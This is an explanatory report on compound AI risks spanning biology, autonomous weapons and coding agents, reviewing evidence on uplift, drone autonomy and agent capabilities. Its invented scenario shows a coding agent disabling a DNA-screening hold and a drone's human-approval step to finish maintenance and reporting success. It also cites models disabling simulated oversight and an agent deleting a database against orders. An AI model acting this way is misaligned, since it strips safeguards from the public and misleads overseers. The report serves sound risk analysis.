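# Compound AI risks across biology, autonomous weapons and coding agents

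## What compound AI risk means

Compound AI risk is the risk that arises when AI-related hazards interact. The word "compound" comes from the study of natural disasters. A drought and a heatwave in the same summer, for example, can do more damage than they would in different years. The AI hazards include biological design tools (AI models that propose or evaluate proteins, genes or other biological molecules), autonomous weapons (weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action) and coding agents (AI agents that write, run and change software). An AI agent is a system that takes many steps towards a goal and uses tools such as a browser or a command line.

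Biologists oversee the risks in biology, arms-control lawyers those of autonomous weapons, and software engineers those of coding agents, mostly with separate laws, agencies and tests. This separation suits hazards that stay within one field. But drones and companies that make DNA to order both run on software, and the same coding agent may maintain the software for both.

A risk counts as compound if it differs from the sum of the separate risks, either because the hazards share a cause or because one of them changes the likelihood or the harm of another. The definition has "differs" and not "exceeds" because hazards sometimes cancel, as when heavy rain puts out a wildfire. PreventionWeb's *Compound risk*, a reference page for disaster planners, keeps to the worrying direction and speaks of impacts "greater than the sum of individual events". (A "compound AI system", meaning software built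 from several models, is something else.)

### Hazard, threat, vulnerability and consequence

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) points out that AI papers often use "hazard", "risk" and "threat" as synonyms, although the fields these terms come from distinguish between them.

A hazard is a technology, activity or event that can cause harm. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, gives a similar definition and defines risk as the combination of the probability and the severity of a harm. A large hazard can therefore pose a small risk. A reservoir above a town is always a hazard, but the risk depends on the state of the dam and on how many people live below.

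Three more terms describe the parts of a risk. The threat is who or what may cause the harm, the vulnerability is the weakness that lets it happen, and the consequence is the harm that follows. In the earlier example of the company that makes DNA to order, the hazard is the manufacture of DNA, which is harmless and useful nearly all of the time. The threat might be a customer who wants part of a dangerous virus. Such companies check what customers order and who the customers are, which is called synthesis screening. The vulnerability is a check that misses the order, and the consequence would be an outbreak.

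Security specialists usually have a person in mind when they use the words "threat" and "vulnerability". Bengio and colleagues describe a vulnerability as a flaw that a malicious actor could exploit, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026), a think-tank report on AI and global security, describes threat in terms of actors, intentions and capabilities. Read strictly, these descriptions leave little room for accidents, in which a weakness causes harm that nobody intended. "Who or what" is deliberately wider, so that a faulty coding agent can count as a threat. *Converging Risks* makes a similar point when it notes that weak oversight of a powerful AI system, which is a vulnerability, could turn the system itself into a threat.

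### Common cause, cascade and overlap

When the power fails in a block of flats, the lift stops, the freezers thaw and the entry phone goes dead. None of these failures caused another, and repairing the lift does nothing for the freezers. The power failure is a common cause, which is a single fault, actor or tool that produces failures in several places at once. A common cause is easy to miss because a person who inspects only the lift, or only the freezers, finds nothing that points to the other. It also defeats backups, since a spare freezer on the same circuit loses power too.

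AI can easily become a common cause of failure because many organisations rent the same few models. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, warn that when essential institutions depend on shared models, infrastructure or decision pipelines, their failures may become correlated. Bengio and colleagues say that AI agents that share a base model or a set of tools may also fail together. Their assessment, which drew on research published before December 2025, adds that evidence of this from deployed systems was still limited.

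In a cascade, one failure causes the next. Bengio and colleagues give an example from New York after Hurricane Sandy in 2012. The airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights still ran late because road and rail delays kept airline staff from getting to work. The order of events matters, and breaking any link stops the chain. If the staff had lived within walking distance of the airports, the road and rail delays would not have held up the flights. For AI, *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) gives an illustrative chain in which a race between states to build AI leads to geopolitical tension, and an authoritarian regime then uses AI in a cyberattack on an autonomous weapons system. Nobody has shown how likely any of these links is.

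Risks can overlap without any connection between their causes. Suppose two kitchens catch fire on the same night in a town with one fire engine. Either fire alone would destroy only a kitchen, but together they destroy a kitchen and a whole house, because the engine is across town at the first fire when the second starts. The first fire makes the second worse without making it more likely, which is enough to meet the definition of a compound risk. The outcome depends on the capacity to respond, and PreventionWeb notes that several stresses at once can exhaust that capacity faster than one. A disease outbreak and a cyberattack on hospitals in the same week would strain the same wards.

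Real events seldom follow only one pattern. *Advancing research on compound weather and climate events* reports that extreme heat and drought in Rio de Janeiro in the summer of 2014–15 did more harm together than either would have done alone. Residents installed water tanks to cope with the drought, and researchers later linked the additional tanks to excess deaths in a severe outbreak of dengue, a mosquito-borne disease. The heat and drought overlapped, and a sensible defence against the drought then became part of a cascade that led to another hazard.

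Distinguishing the patterns is useful because they need different remedies. Spare fire engines, for example, help with an overlap but not with a shared fuse. The names vary between sources. The IPCC, the United Nations panel that assesses climate science, distinguishes risks that compound, cascade and aggregate. It uses "compound" for only one of several patterns, and its "aggregate" covers roughly what this report calls an overlap.

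### From reactor accidents to AI

Sociologists were debating accidents of this kind in nuclear plants long before coding agents existed. The best-known pessimistic account is Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984). Perrow's normal accident theory concerns systems with two properties. The first is complex interaction, which means that the parts affect one another in ways that are unexpected and hard to follow. The second is tight coupling, which means that processes follow one another with so little slack that a failure spreads faster than operators can diagnose or contain it. If a system has only one of these properties, its operators have a chance to catch a failure in time. In a complex but slow organisation, somebody has time to find the mistake, and on a fast but simple production line, everybody can see what has gone wrong. In a system with both properties, small failures that would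 each be harmless can combine in ways nobody foresaw, and the effects spread too fast for anyone to respond. Perrow called such accidents normal because they follow from the structure of the system. They can happen without negligence or malice, so better staff and stricter rules can't prevent them altogether.

On this view, aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear power stations should have frequent disasters. Researchers who studied them replied that they did not. High-reliability theory, which Todd LaPorte and Paula Consolini set out in an early account in 1991, attributes this to how these organisations work. They test and monitor continuously, they study near misses as well as accidents, everyone knows who is responsible for what, and the people closest to a problem can stop operations. The two theories disagree about whether good organisation can make up for a dangerous structure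 or only postpone the accident.

The optimistic theory is the harder of the two to apply to AI, because its evidence comes from places where one management controls the whole hazard. In AI, a common cause can affect dozens of unconnected organisations, and nobody manages all of them. The Federation of American Scientists raises the same difficulty and adds that AI systems leave less time for people to intervene, that their opacity hides the weak signals careful operators rely on, and that people grow complacent about a machine that is usually right. It also doubts that a safety culture survives well under commercial competition. Normal accident theory has a different weakness. It identifies the systems in which to expect accidents but gives no rate, so a long safe record doesn't count against it, and a regulator can't use it to estimate how soon an accident will happen.

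Climate science brought the habit of counting. *Scoping review of the societal impacts of compound climate events* traces the first definition of a compound event to an IPCC special report, which appeared in 2012 and listed three forms: several events at the same time in one place, at the same time across several regions, or in quick succession in one place. The events need not be extreme taken singly. Researchers were slow to adopt the definition and went on using a crowd of rival terms. *A typology of compound weather and climate events*, a review from 2020, proposed four classes instead:

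- preconditioned events, in which an earlier state of the weather or climate makes a hazard's effects worse, as saturated ground does for a storm;
- multivariate events, in which several drivers or hazards together produce one impact;
- temporally compounding events, in which hazards come one after another;
- spatially compounding events, in which hazards in several connected places add up to one impact.

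Much of this applies to AI. A DNA supplier whose checks have lapsed is in something like a preconditioned state, and may stay there for months before anything tests it. The warning about method also applies. *Global multi-hazard risk assessment in a changing climate* describes the usual first step beyond single hazards, assessing each one and combining the results as if they were independent, and argues that this neglects the order of events and the chance that they coincide. The analogy fails in two ways. First, an attacker may study defences in advance, unlike a storm. Second, climate scientists have long records of rainfall and temperature, while records of AI agents at work in many organisations go back only a few years.

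In AI policy, this idea is called convergence. *AI Convergence*, a policy page from the non-profit Future of Life Institute, notes that AI is dual-use, meaning that it serves both peaceful and harmful purposes, and argues that it can amplify the dual-use character of other technologies. The Institute says policy thinkers have examined each technology in isolation and assumed that the threats hardly interact. It wants a typology of convergence risks with two branches, "convergence by technology" and "convergence by security environment", but does little to explain either. Its own work pairs AI with one older danger at a time: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and nuclear weapons. It pays less attention to how these dangers affect one another, such as how a cyber failure might weaken a defence against disease.

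Bengio and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides the subject in a similar way, with separate sections on cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, and the reliability of agents, but none on autonomous weapons. Links between the risks come up mostly in the pages on resilience, where Bengio and colleagues write that brittleness in one domain can create or worsen vulnerabilities in others. Alondra Nelson, a senior adviser to the report, put more weight on these links at the India AI Impact Summit. "It is not the individual risks," Nelson said, as quoted in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *When Autonomous AI Tests the Limits of Oversight*. "It is the compounding of those risks together." Nelson's examples were manipulation, lost jobs, eroded autonomy and public anxiety, which harm a society gradually and have little to do with laboratories or drones. The term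 "systemic risk" often appears in the same discussions but differs from compound risk. Bengio and colleagues use it for risks to society and the economy from widespread AI, and the European Union's AI Act uses it for risks specific to the most capable general-purpose models.

*Converging Risks* (May 2026) is the work in this line that focuses on interactions between risks. Scientists who had built the first atomic bombs founded the organisation behind it in 1945. With the Future of Life Institute as partner and funder, the organisation held six roundtables in 2025 and 2026, on nuclear command, biosecurity, cybersecurity, military uses of AI, highly autonomous frontier systems, and the connections across domains. It also gave six briefings to policymakers and their offices. More than 300 people took part in the workshops, including officials, academics and staff of AI companies. According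 to the Federation of American Scientists' *AI Didn't Invent Existential Risk* (2026), a short article on the project, the work lasted 18 months and its main lesson is that AI changes the speed, scale, complexity and interaction of existing risks.

That origin bears on how much weight the report can carry. It is a synthesis of expert discussion, and its makers say that they were not after consensus. They ran no experiment and measured no rate of failure. Nor is it independent confirmation of the convergence thesis, since the institute that paid for the project was already promoting the thesis. Its value lies in the framework, which it borrows from American national-security practice:

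risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

Because the terms multiply, bringing any one of them close to zero brings the risk close to zero, so a government can work on whichever is easiest to reduce. Polio vaccination made people less vulnerable and left the virus fewer hosts, and the risk fell steeply although the virus still exists. Hotlines between Cold War capitals reduced vulnerability to misunderstandings without removing any warheads. The Federation of American Scientists argues that AI complicates this approach because it can raise all three terms at once, by making attackers more capable, adding complexity in which faults can hide, and speeding up events so that harm spreads before anyone responds. The Federation offers the formula as a heuristic, since in practice the terms influence one another, and uses it as the basis for a set of recommendations, the first of which concerns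 the government's own technical competence.

### The maintenance accident

The following accident is invented. The companies do not exist and the events did not happen.

A software firm sells a coding agent to several thousand customers, who use it for routine maintenance. One customer is a DNA supplier whose screening software flags suspicious orders and holds them until an employee reviews them. During an update, the hold prevents a job from finishing, so the agent disables the hold, completes the update and reports success. The software still flags suspicious orders, but they now go straight to production without review.

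Another customer is a contractor that builds drones. Its control software requires a person to approve each attack. When a maintenance job stalls on this step, the agent again removes what is blocking it. The drone can now select and attack a target with no further human action, so it meets the definition of an autonomous weapon, although the contractor designed and sold it as something else. Neither customer knows of the other. If either notices the problem, it will treat it as a local bug and fix it.

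This is a common cause of both failures; the supplier's failure did not lead to the contractor's. Inspecting either firm alone would not reveal the connection. So far, nobody has been harmed. At the supplier, the vulnerability has risen sharply, but the threat may be absent. If no dangerous order ever arrives, the product in the formula stays at zero. At the contractor, harm will occur only if somebody flies the drone and it picks the wrong target.

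There is evidence for some of the steps. Bengio and colleagues report laboratory tests in which models disabled simulated oversight mechanisms after receiving a goal and an instruction to reach it "at all costs". The invented agent had only a dull job to finish, with no such instruction, and it was operating in real businesses rather than a simulation. The tests also do not show whether the same agent would make the same mistake at two very different firms, or whether both firms would fail to notice. Sienicki and Sienicki insist that evidence for one step in any chain of events does not automatically support the whole pathway.

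Small changes to the story would bring in the other patterns. The firm behind the agent might discover the fault and withdraw the agent from every customer overnight. If a hospital network relied on the agent to keep its patient records running, the repair would start a cascade. Or a dangerous order and a mistaken drone attack might come to light in the same week. The supplier and the contractor would then both call the software firm, which has one team able to work out what the agent changed and several thousand other customers waiting for an answer.

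## How serious each of the three hazards is on its own

In the maintenance accident, a coding agent removed one safeguard at a DNA supplier and another at a drone contractor. How much that matters depends on what the safeguards were preventing. The lapse at the supplier would be an emergency if thousands of people could turn a dangerous order of DNA into a disease, but only an embarrassment if hardly anyone could. So before looking for links between the hazards, an assessor needs to know what AI can do now in each area, what still limits the harm, and how far to trust the evidence.

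Much of the evidence concerns uplift, which is how much more a person can do with AI than with other available tools. A chatbot that explains something no better than a free textbook provides no uplift.

### Biology

Two kinds of AI matter in biology, and they help different people. A large language model (LLM), such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, answers questions in ordinary language. It can explain a procedure or suggest why an experiment failed, and people with no training can use it. A biological design tool works on molecules. The user specifies, for example, a protein that a new drug should attach to, and the tool returns shapes or sequences that may attach to it. The tool doesn't teach biology, and its output is of little use to someone who can't judge it or make it. LLMs could bring more people up to an existing level of skill, while design tools could take skilled people further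 than they could go alone.

In *Quo Vadis?*, a survey of AI in science, Jedlička (2026) separates specialised systems from assistants in much the same way, but warns that the categories overlap. This overlap is growing each year. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief*, the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, that biologists now acknowledge using LLMs almost as often as specialised tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes. Coding agents can also run some design tools for users, according to GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*.

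General models have begun to design molecules too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, from 24 November 2026, describes models that design proteins with reasoning and ordinary code. In the main laboratory experiment, GPT-6.2 proposed shapes for small proteins meant to attach to five targets. Specialised models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and picked the candidates worth testing. Of the 322 designs tested, 35 (about 11%) attached to their target, with at least one success for each target. 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site Phoenix, compares this with the 19% given in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a dedicated design tool. The comparison is loose because the figures come from separate experiments. On a computer benchmark, 43.7% of designs from OpenAI's newest internal model met the criteria, against 27.8%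 for RFdiffusion, but the new model's designs have not yet been tested in the laboratory.

The model did much better when it had an existing molecule to work from. It rewrote the binding parts of several small antibodies, and 128 of the 182 new versions attached to their targets (70%). Of 272 new versions based on fragments of antibodies that doctors already use as medicines, 179 still attached to their targets (66%).

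Success in these experiments means that a protein binds to its target in a laboratory test, which is an early step towards a medicine. It doesn't show that the protein has any effect in a living body, and it is very far from creating an organism that spreads. The result matters for the baseline because a subscription to a general model could eventually replace specialist software and the training people need to use it. In the main experiment, specialised models still did part of the work.

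The broadest assessment of the dedicated tools is the *Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools*, published in 2025 by RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. It assessed 57 leading tools and placed 13 in the group of highest concern. Eight of those 13 were fully open, so anyone could download them, and the downloaded copies can't be recalled. The index rates potential for misuse and contains no evidence that any of the 13 has made a harmful project succeed. A user would still need the training to know what to ask for and how to use the answer.

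*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on advice from general models. It was the largest public trial of its kind, and the research organisation Active Site ran it in the summer of 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly divided them into two groups. One group had the internet without AI, and the other had the internet plus the best models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. For eight weeks the participants worked alone and without instruction in a fully equipped laboratory, on five tasks that together served as a proxy for building a virus from its genetic sequence.

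Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence of tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). With only nine finishers, the trial could not determine whether AI helped or hindered. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubled it.

The AI group did better on partial measures. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. The AI group also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues monitored. When they pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI raised success on a typical task about 1.4-fold, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They pooled the tasks after seeing how few people had finished, so this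 estimate deserves less weight than their planned comparison. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model.

The effect is much larger on computer-based tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to LLMs raised novices' accuracy on biology problems from about 5% to over 17%. The headline figure of 4.16 times is an odds ratio, and accuracy rose a little more than threefold. On a test of long written answers, however, the group without AI scored slightly higher.

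One explanation for the gap between results on screen and in the laboratory is tacit knowledge, the feel for a procedure that people gain by doing it. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found that this was only part of the explanation. They re-examined the Active Site participants' notebooks and conversations with the models, focusing on a task in which people had to choose materials from a list before doing the work by hand. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials. Only 12 people finished the task, which suggested that the handwork was the obstacle. But many of the 56 had requested wrong materials as well, and only 29 went on to use a combination and a method that could have worked. The success rate at the bench was 41% among those 29, compared with 21% among the 56.

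Much of the failure therefore came from bad advice on a problem that needs no manual skill. Rodriguez and colleagues add that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes and handle badly written questions better. The 41% may somewhat overstate the novices' ability, since those who chose correctly could also have been the more careful workers.

Newer models know more about biology. *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), by the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, says that this OpenAI model, released to a limited group in June 2026, beat every earlier model on three of the four knowledge tests it was given. EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, found that models answered biology questions better but still struggled to complete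 a DNA-design task from beginning to end. The article followed a speech on 13 October in which Ken McCallum, the head of Britain's domestic security service, warned that AI could change the threat from biological weapons.

A model's score on a knowledge test does not measure how dangerous the model is. A member of the Active Site team, writing for METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, recalls that by early 2025 one OpenAI model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. A few months later, models of that generation did not help more novices complete laboratory work. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) is about this gap between what the tests measure and what an estimate of real risk would need.

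Laboratory skill and materials still matter because a model produces only text or files, and causing harm would require a physical product. Somebody has to obtain equipment and supplies, make the product, notice when a step has gone wrong and start again, all without attracting attention. Suppliers can also refuse to sell to them. Automation removes some of this work. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, describes a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn plain-language requests into experiments on DNA. But people had built and configured the laboratory, and they prepared the chemicals, restocked the supplies and stepped in when equipment failed.

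The height of the skill barrier is disputed. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), drawing on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that the simplest route to misuse needs only foundational skills, so security planners shouldn't rely on attackers' inexperience. The trial gives some support to both sides, since five of the 76 people working without AI or a teacher finished the core sequence in eight weeks.

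Even a large uplift in wet lab skill would not raise the risk in proportion. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters predicted that if a future trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. Their estimate is a judgement rather than a measurement, but a less-than-proportional increase makes sense because skill is one of several obstacles. The baseline's main weakness is its age, since the reassuring laboratory result comes from models that are now about eighteen months old.

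### Autonomous weapons

With drones, what matters is who or what picks the target. Under remote control, a pilot watches the drone's video and steers it until impact. If the enemy jams the radio link, the pilot loses the drone. With automated terminal guidance, the pilot marks a target on the screen and software steers the drone over the last stretch, where jamming is often worst. A person has still chosen the target, but once the link is gone, nobody can call off the attack if an ambulance pulls up beside the target. With autonomous target selection, someone sends the drone to an area, and the software looks for things that resemble a target and attacks one. Of the three, only this last kind of drone meets the definition of an autonomous weapon.

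Weapons that attack without an operator's approval are older than the current wave of AI. The Harpy, an Israeli drone from the 1990s, circles until it detects an enemy radar and then dives into it. A working radar is easy to identify because it transmits and few other things resemble it. People are harder to identify, since a person carrying a rifle looks much like a person carrying a spade. AI could allow weapons to recognise targets by sight, which would let them attack a far larger range of targets, including people.

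In Ukraine, terminal guidance is the well-documented part of weapon autonomy. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, reported in March 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. At that rate, one or two drones can do a job that used to take eight or nine. The autonomy she described is partial: software takes over navigation and the final approach, but people still decide whether to attack. Her percentages come from practitioners' accounts, not a controlled trial, so they are better evidence that the effect is large than of its exact size. Both armies also get around jamming without AI by flying drones on a long fibre-optic cable, which keeps the pilot in control to the end.

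The claims about autonomous target selection are weaker. A United Nations panel of experts on Libya wrote in 2021 that forces there had used the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone, and described it as programmed to attack without a data link to its operator. The panel did not establish that a drone had chosen a target by itself or that anyone had died that way, and the manufacturer's chief executive said the drone could not attack without an operator's order. In October 2023, *New Scientist* reported that Saker, a Ukrainian developer, said its drones had attacked without human oversight on a small scale. In June 2025, Ukrainian military intelligence said that a Russian drone, the V2U, could search for and select targets with AI, citing the computing hardware in captured examples.

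Each of these accounts comes from someone with a reason to exaggerate or deny. Manufacturers want customers, and armies at war benefit from making the enemy's weapons sound sinister. Physical evidence is also limited. A camera and processor that can follow a target marked by a pilot can often run software that finds targets itself, so a wreck may show that a drone could have selected its own target, but not that it did. That depends on a software setting known only to the people who launched the drone.

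The war in Gaza shows why the three categories don't cover everything. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine *+972* reported that the army had used a system called Lavender to mark as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on each name before approving a strike. The army denied using AI to identify militants and described the system as a database that helps analysts cross-check intelligence. Lavender doesn't launch strikes, so it is not an autonomous weapon under any definition. But if the magazine's sources are right, the officers' review added very little, and the strikes would still have counted as human decisions under a rule that requires only human approval.

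The main limit on the harm from autonomous targeting is how reliably software can recognize targets. Smoke, decoys, camouflage and bad weather all make targets harder to identify on camera, and a commander whose own soldiers are within range has a strong reason not to let software choose. Small drones also carry a small charge for a short distance, so the damage grows with the number that a side can build and deliver. This is a low barrier for a state at war. Ukrainian officials put the country's 2024 output at around two million drones of all kinds, nearly all of them controlled by a pilot. A small group could buy and adapt a handful of drones but would find mass production much harder.

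An assessor should treat the 2025 figures as a minimum. Jamming gives both sides a reason to move decisions onto the weapons themselves, and each new countermeasure pushes them to move more. The armies have every reason to keep secret how far they have gone since then.

### Coding agents

Coding agents need no laboratory or factory, and a copy costs almost nothing. They are also the easiest of the three hazards to measure, because a test can automatically check whether a program works.

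The best-known measure is METR's time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that an agent is predicted to complete with a given reliability, usually 50%. An agent with a two-hour horizon fails about half the tasks that take an expert two hours, though it may need only ten minutes for the ones it completes. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in November that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, compared with about one hour in March 2025. The horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

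Statisticians trust the trend in METR's time horizons more than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's earlier analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. A horizon of 27 hours could then be anywhere from about 12 to about 62 hours. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, so the early increase in the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was a much smaller achievement than the later increase from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

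A stronger criticism is that tidy test tasks don't represent real work. At an 80% success rate, time horizons estimated from METR's measure were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's, according to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026). METR's own results support this criticism for work that calls for judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

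This is less reassuring for security, because breaking into a computer resembles the tidy tasks more than the messy ones. The attacker finds out at once whether an attempt has worked and can try again. OpenAI rates its GPT-6 Astra model "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top grade on the company's own scale of dangerous capabilities. Without its safeguards, Astra scored 100% on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, compared with 78.5% for the company's previous best model. Astra scored 42.4% on a second test of the same ability, so the perfect score reflects the limits of the first test as well as the strength of the model.

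Safeguards on commercial models help only while the models people could use instead are weaker. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model without a company monitoring its use. AISI found that recent open-weight models match the cyber abilities leading closed models had 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025, it measured a gap of 6 to 10 months. In a controlled test by Epoch AI, summarised by Bogaart and colleagues, an open-weight model built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, using security fixes that had not yet reached users.

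Attackers had used agents well before that. In August 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, reported that a criminal had used its coding agent to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including hospitals and emergency services, and to demand payment for not publishing it. In November it reported an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations, which it attributed to a group working for the Chinese state. Anthropic estimated that the agent did 80 to 90% of the work in that campaign, with people stepping in at a handful of decision points. Few of the break-ins succeeded, and the agent hindered its operators by reporting stolen passwords that did not work and presenting public information as secret. Both accounts come from the company whose product the attackers used, and security specialists complained that it had published too little technical detail for anyone to check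 the espionage account.

Coding agents can also cause harm without an attacker. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's live database after the customer had told it to change nothing. Replit's chief executive apologised.

The clearest sign of change across the field is the number of software flaws that people and agents are finding. *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026), from the French technology site Clubic, reported more than 100,000 by mid-November, over twice the total for the year before. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the rise to AI. The share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%, so the number exploited has also doubled, from fewer than 700 to about 1,400. The steady percentage also shows that finding flaws is not the main obstacle for most attackers, who still need a target that has the flaw and is worth the trouble.

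Repair is the slow step for defenders. VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by AI, and another 4,866 that the company had reported to the software's maintainers, according to *Infosecurity Magazine*'s *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). A repair requires someone who understands the program, and many widely used programs have only a few such people. A finished repair protects users only after they install it, and the Firefox test suggests that attackers can now exploit that delay cheaply.

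### The three baselines compared

The ranking of the three hazards depends on whether they are judged by harm already done or by the worst plausible outcome. Weapons have done the most harm so far, although pilots were steering most of the drones responsible. Coding agents come second, with thefts and extortion on record, and biology comes last because nobody has publicly linked an outbreak to AI. But biology has the worst plausible outcome, because a disease can spread far beyond the place where it starts.

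| Hazard | Evidence | Main bottleneck | Speed of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | One large randomised laboratory trial, with models from mid-2025; computer-based tests; binding tests of designed proteins | Laboratory skill, materials and access to DNA | Fast on knowledge and design; unknown in the laboratory since 2025 |
| Autonomous weapons | Good for terminal guidance; mostly claims by interested parties for visual target selection | Reliable recognition of targets; for small groups, production as well | Fast under pressure from jamming, but largely hidden |
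| Coding agents | Repeated measurements; counts of flaws; company accounts of real intrusions | For attackers, reliability and useful targets; for defenders, the time repairs take | Time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months; recorded flaws doubled within a year |

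## How coding agents extend biological and weapons capabilities

A compound risk can arise when ability in one field adds to ability in another. Of the three fields, coding helps the others most, while protein design and drone building don't help each other. Protein designers and drone builders both depend on software, and a coding agent can work on either kind.

Scientific software is often hard to use for reasons that have little to do with science. Research groups typically write programs for their own members, so a newcomer may spend days getting one to run and then find that it can't read another program's files. Coding agents are suited to getting such programs running because they can read the manual, run the program, read the error message and try again. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, King (2026) describes language models as interfaces between scientists, software, databases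 and laboratory equipment. King argues that machines can already do the separate parts of scientific work, and that the central problem is now getting those parts to work together.

Getting a program to run is easier than judging its output. A novice can have a coding agent run protein-design software but can't judge the designs it produces, much as someone who speaks no Japanese can use a translation program to write a letter in Japanese but can't tell whether the letter is rude.

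### Protein-design software

*Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)*, by Cai, Jeyapragasan and colleagues at SecureBio (2026), tested whether 15 general models from 2025 could use such software to redesign a viral protein. Each model had ten attempts at each of nine tasks, one on planning and eight practical. Because the work could help someone cause harm, the researchers kept the virus and the scoring method secret and made none of the designs in a laboratory.

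Seven models from Anthropic and OpenAI refused every task. Of the other eight, only Google's Gemini 3 Pro got a perfect score on every practical task at least once. It was perfect in all ten attempts at finding information and choosing tools, but in only three out of ten on each of two tasks that required more biological judgement. Multiplying its success rates for the eight tasks, as Cai and colleagues suggest, gives it about a 3% chance of getting the whole job right in one attempt.

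Even 3% may overstate the model's ability, because the researchers supplied the correct answers to earlier tasks where later ones needed them, so early mistakes didn't carry over. They also installed the software in advance. This made the test easier, but it also left out part of the likely benefit, since installation is one of the tasks where a coding agent should help a novice most. The models are now about a year old.

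Eleven specialists did three of the tasks without AI and under a time limit. They averaged 0.86 out of 1 on running the design software, the same as the best model. They scored 0.70 on choosing the most promising designs, while the two best models scored 0.90 and 0.92. The gap was widest in planning, where the specialists scored 0.55 and the two best models 0.88. But a language model marked the plans partly on completeness, which may favour models that write at length.

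All the specialists had a doctorate or similar experience, but those who had used this kind of software before scored 0.94 on running it, compared with 0.72 for those who hadn't. An agent could plausibly substitute for that kind of familiarity with a tool.

Open-weight models did worse overall, partly because two of them often gave up without using the software. When those two kept going, they scored 0.96 and 0.97 on the same software task, higher than Gemini 3 Pro. These scores come from a handful of attempts, but they suggest that the models lacked persistence more than skill. Persistence on long tasks has improved quickly since 2025.

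In ordinary research, agents have done better when specialists set up their working environment. *Protein Design with Agent Rosetta* (Teneggi, 2026) describes an agent connected to Rosetta, a long-established program for designing proteins and similar molecules. The agent matched specialised AI models and human experts on standard designs, and also worked with unusual building blocks that those AI models can't handle. But with written instructions alone, it often failed to produce commands that Rosetta could use. It needed a purpose-built environment that presented the program's functions in a form it could work with. Building such an environment takes expertise, but if the builder shares it, others don't have to build their own.

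### Automated laboratories

After a protein is designed on a computer, someone still has to make it. Automated laboratories, which predate language models, can do some of this physical work. King dates the first AI system to control laboratory equipment to 1990. A later robot called Adam was the first machine to make a scientific discovery by itself. It formed hypotheses about yeast genes, chose and ran the experiments, and interpreted the results. Specialists had built Adam for that one line of work, whereas language models make it possible to operate many kinds of equipment through requests in ordinary language.

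In *From Prompts to Protocols*, Angelopoulos, Cahoon and Alterovitz (2026) built an agent that turns a scientist's request into a protocol, the list of steps that the laboratory's machines carry out. It produced a valid protocol on the first attempt 97% of the time and cut the number of on-screen actions roughly tenfold. All three laboratories were simulated, so the tests could not include physical problems such as spills, clogs or supplies running out.

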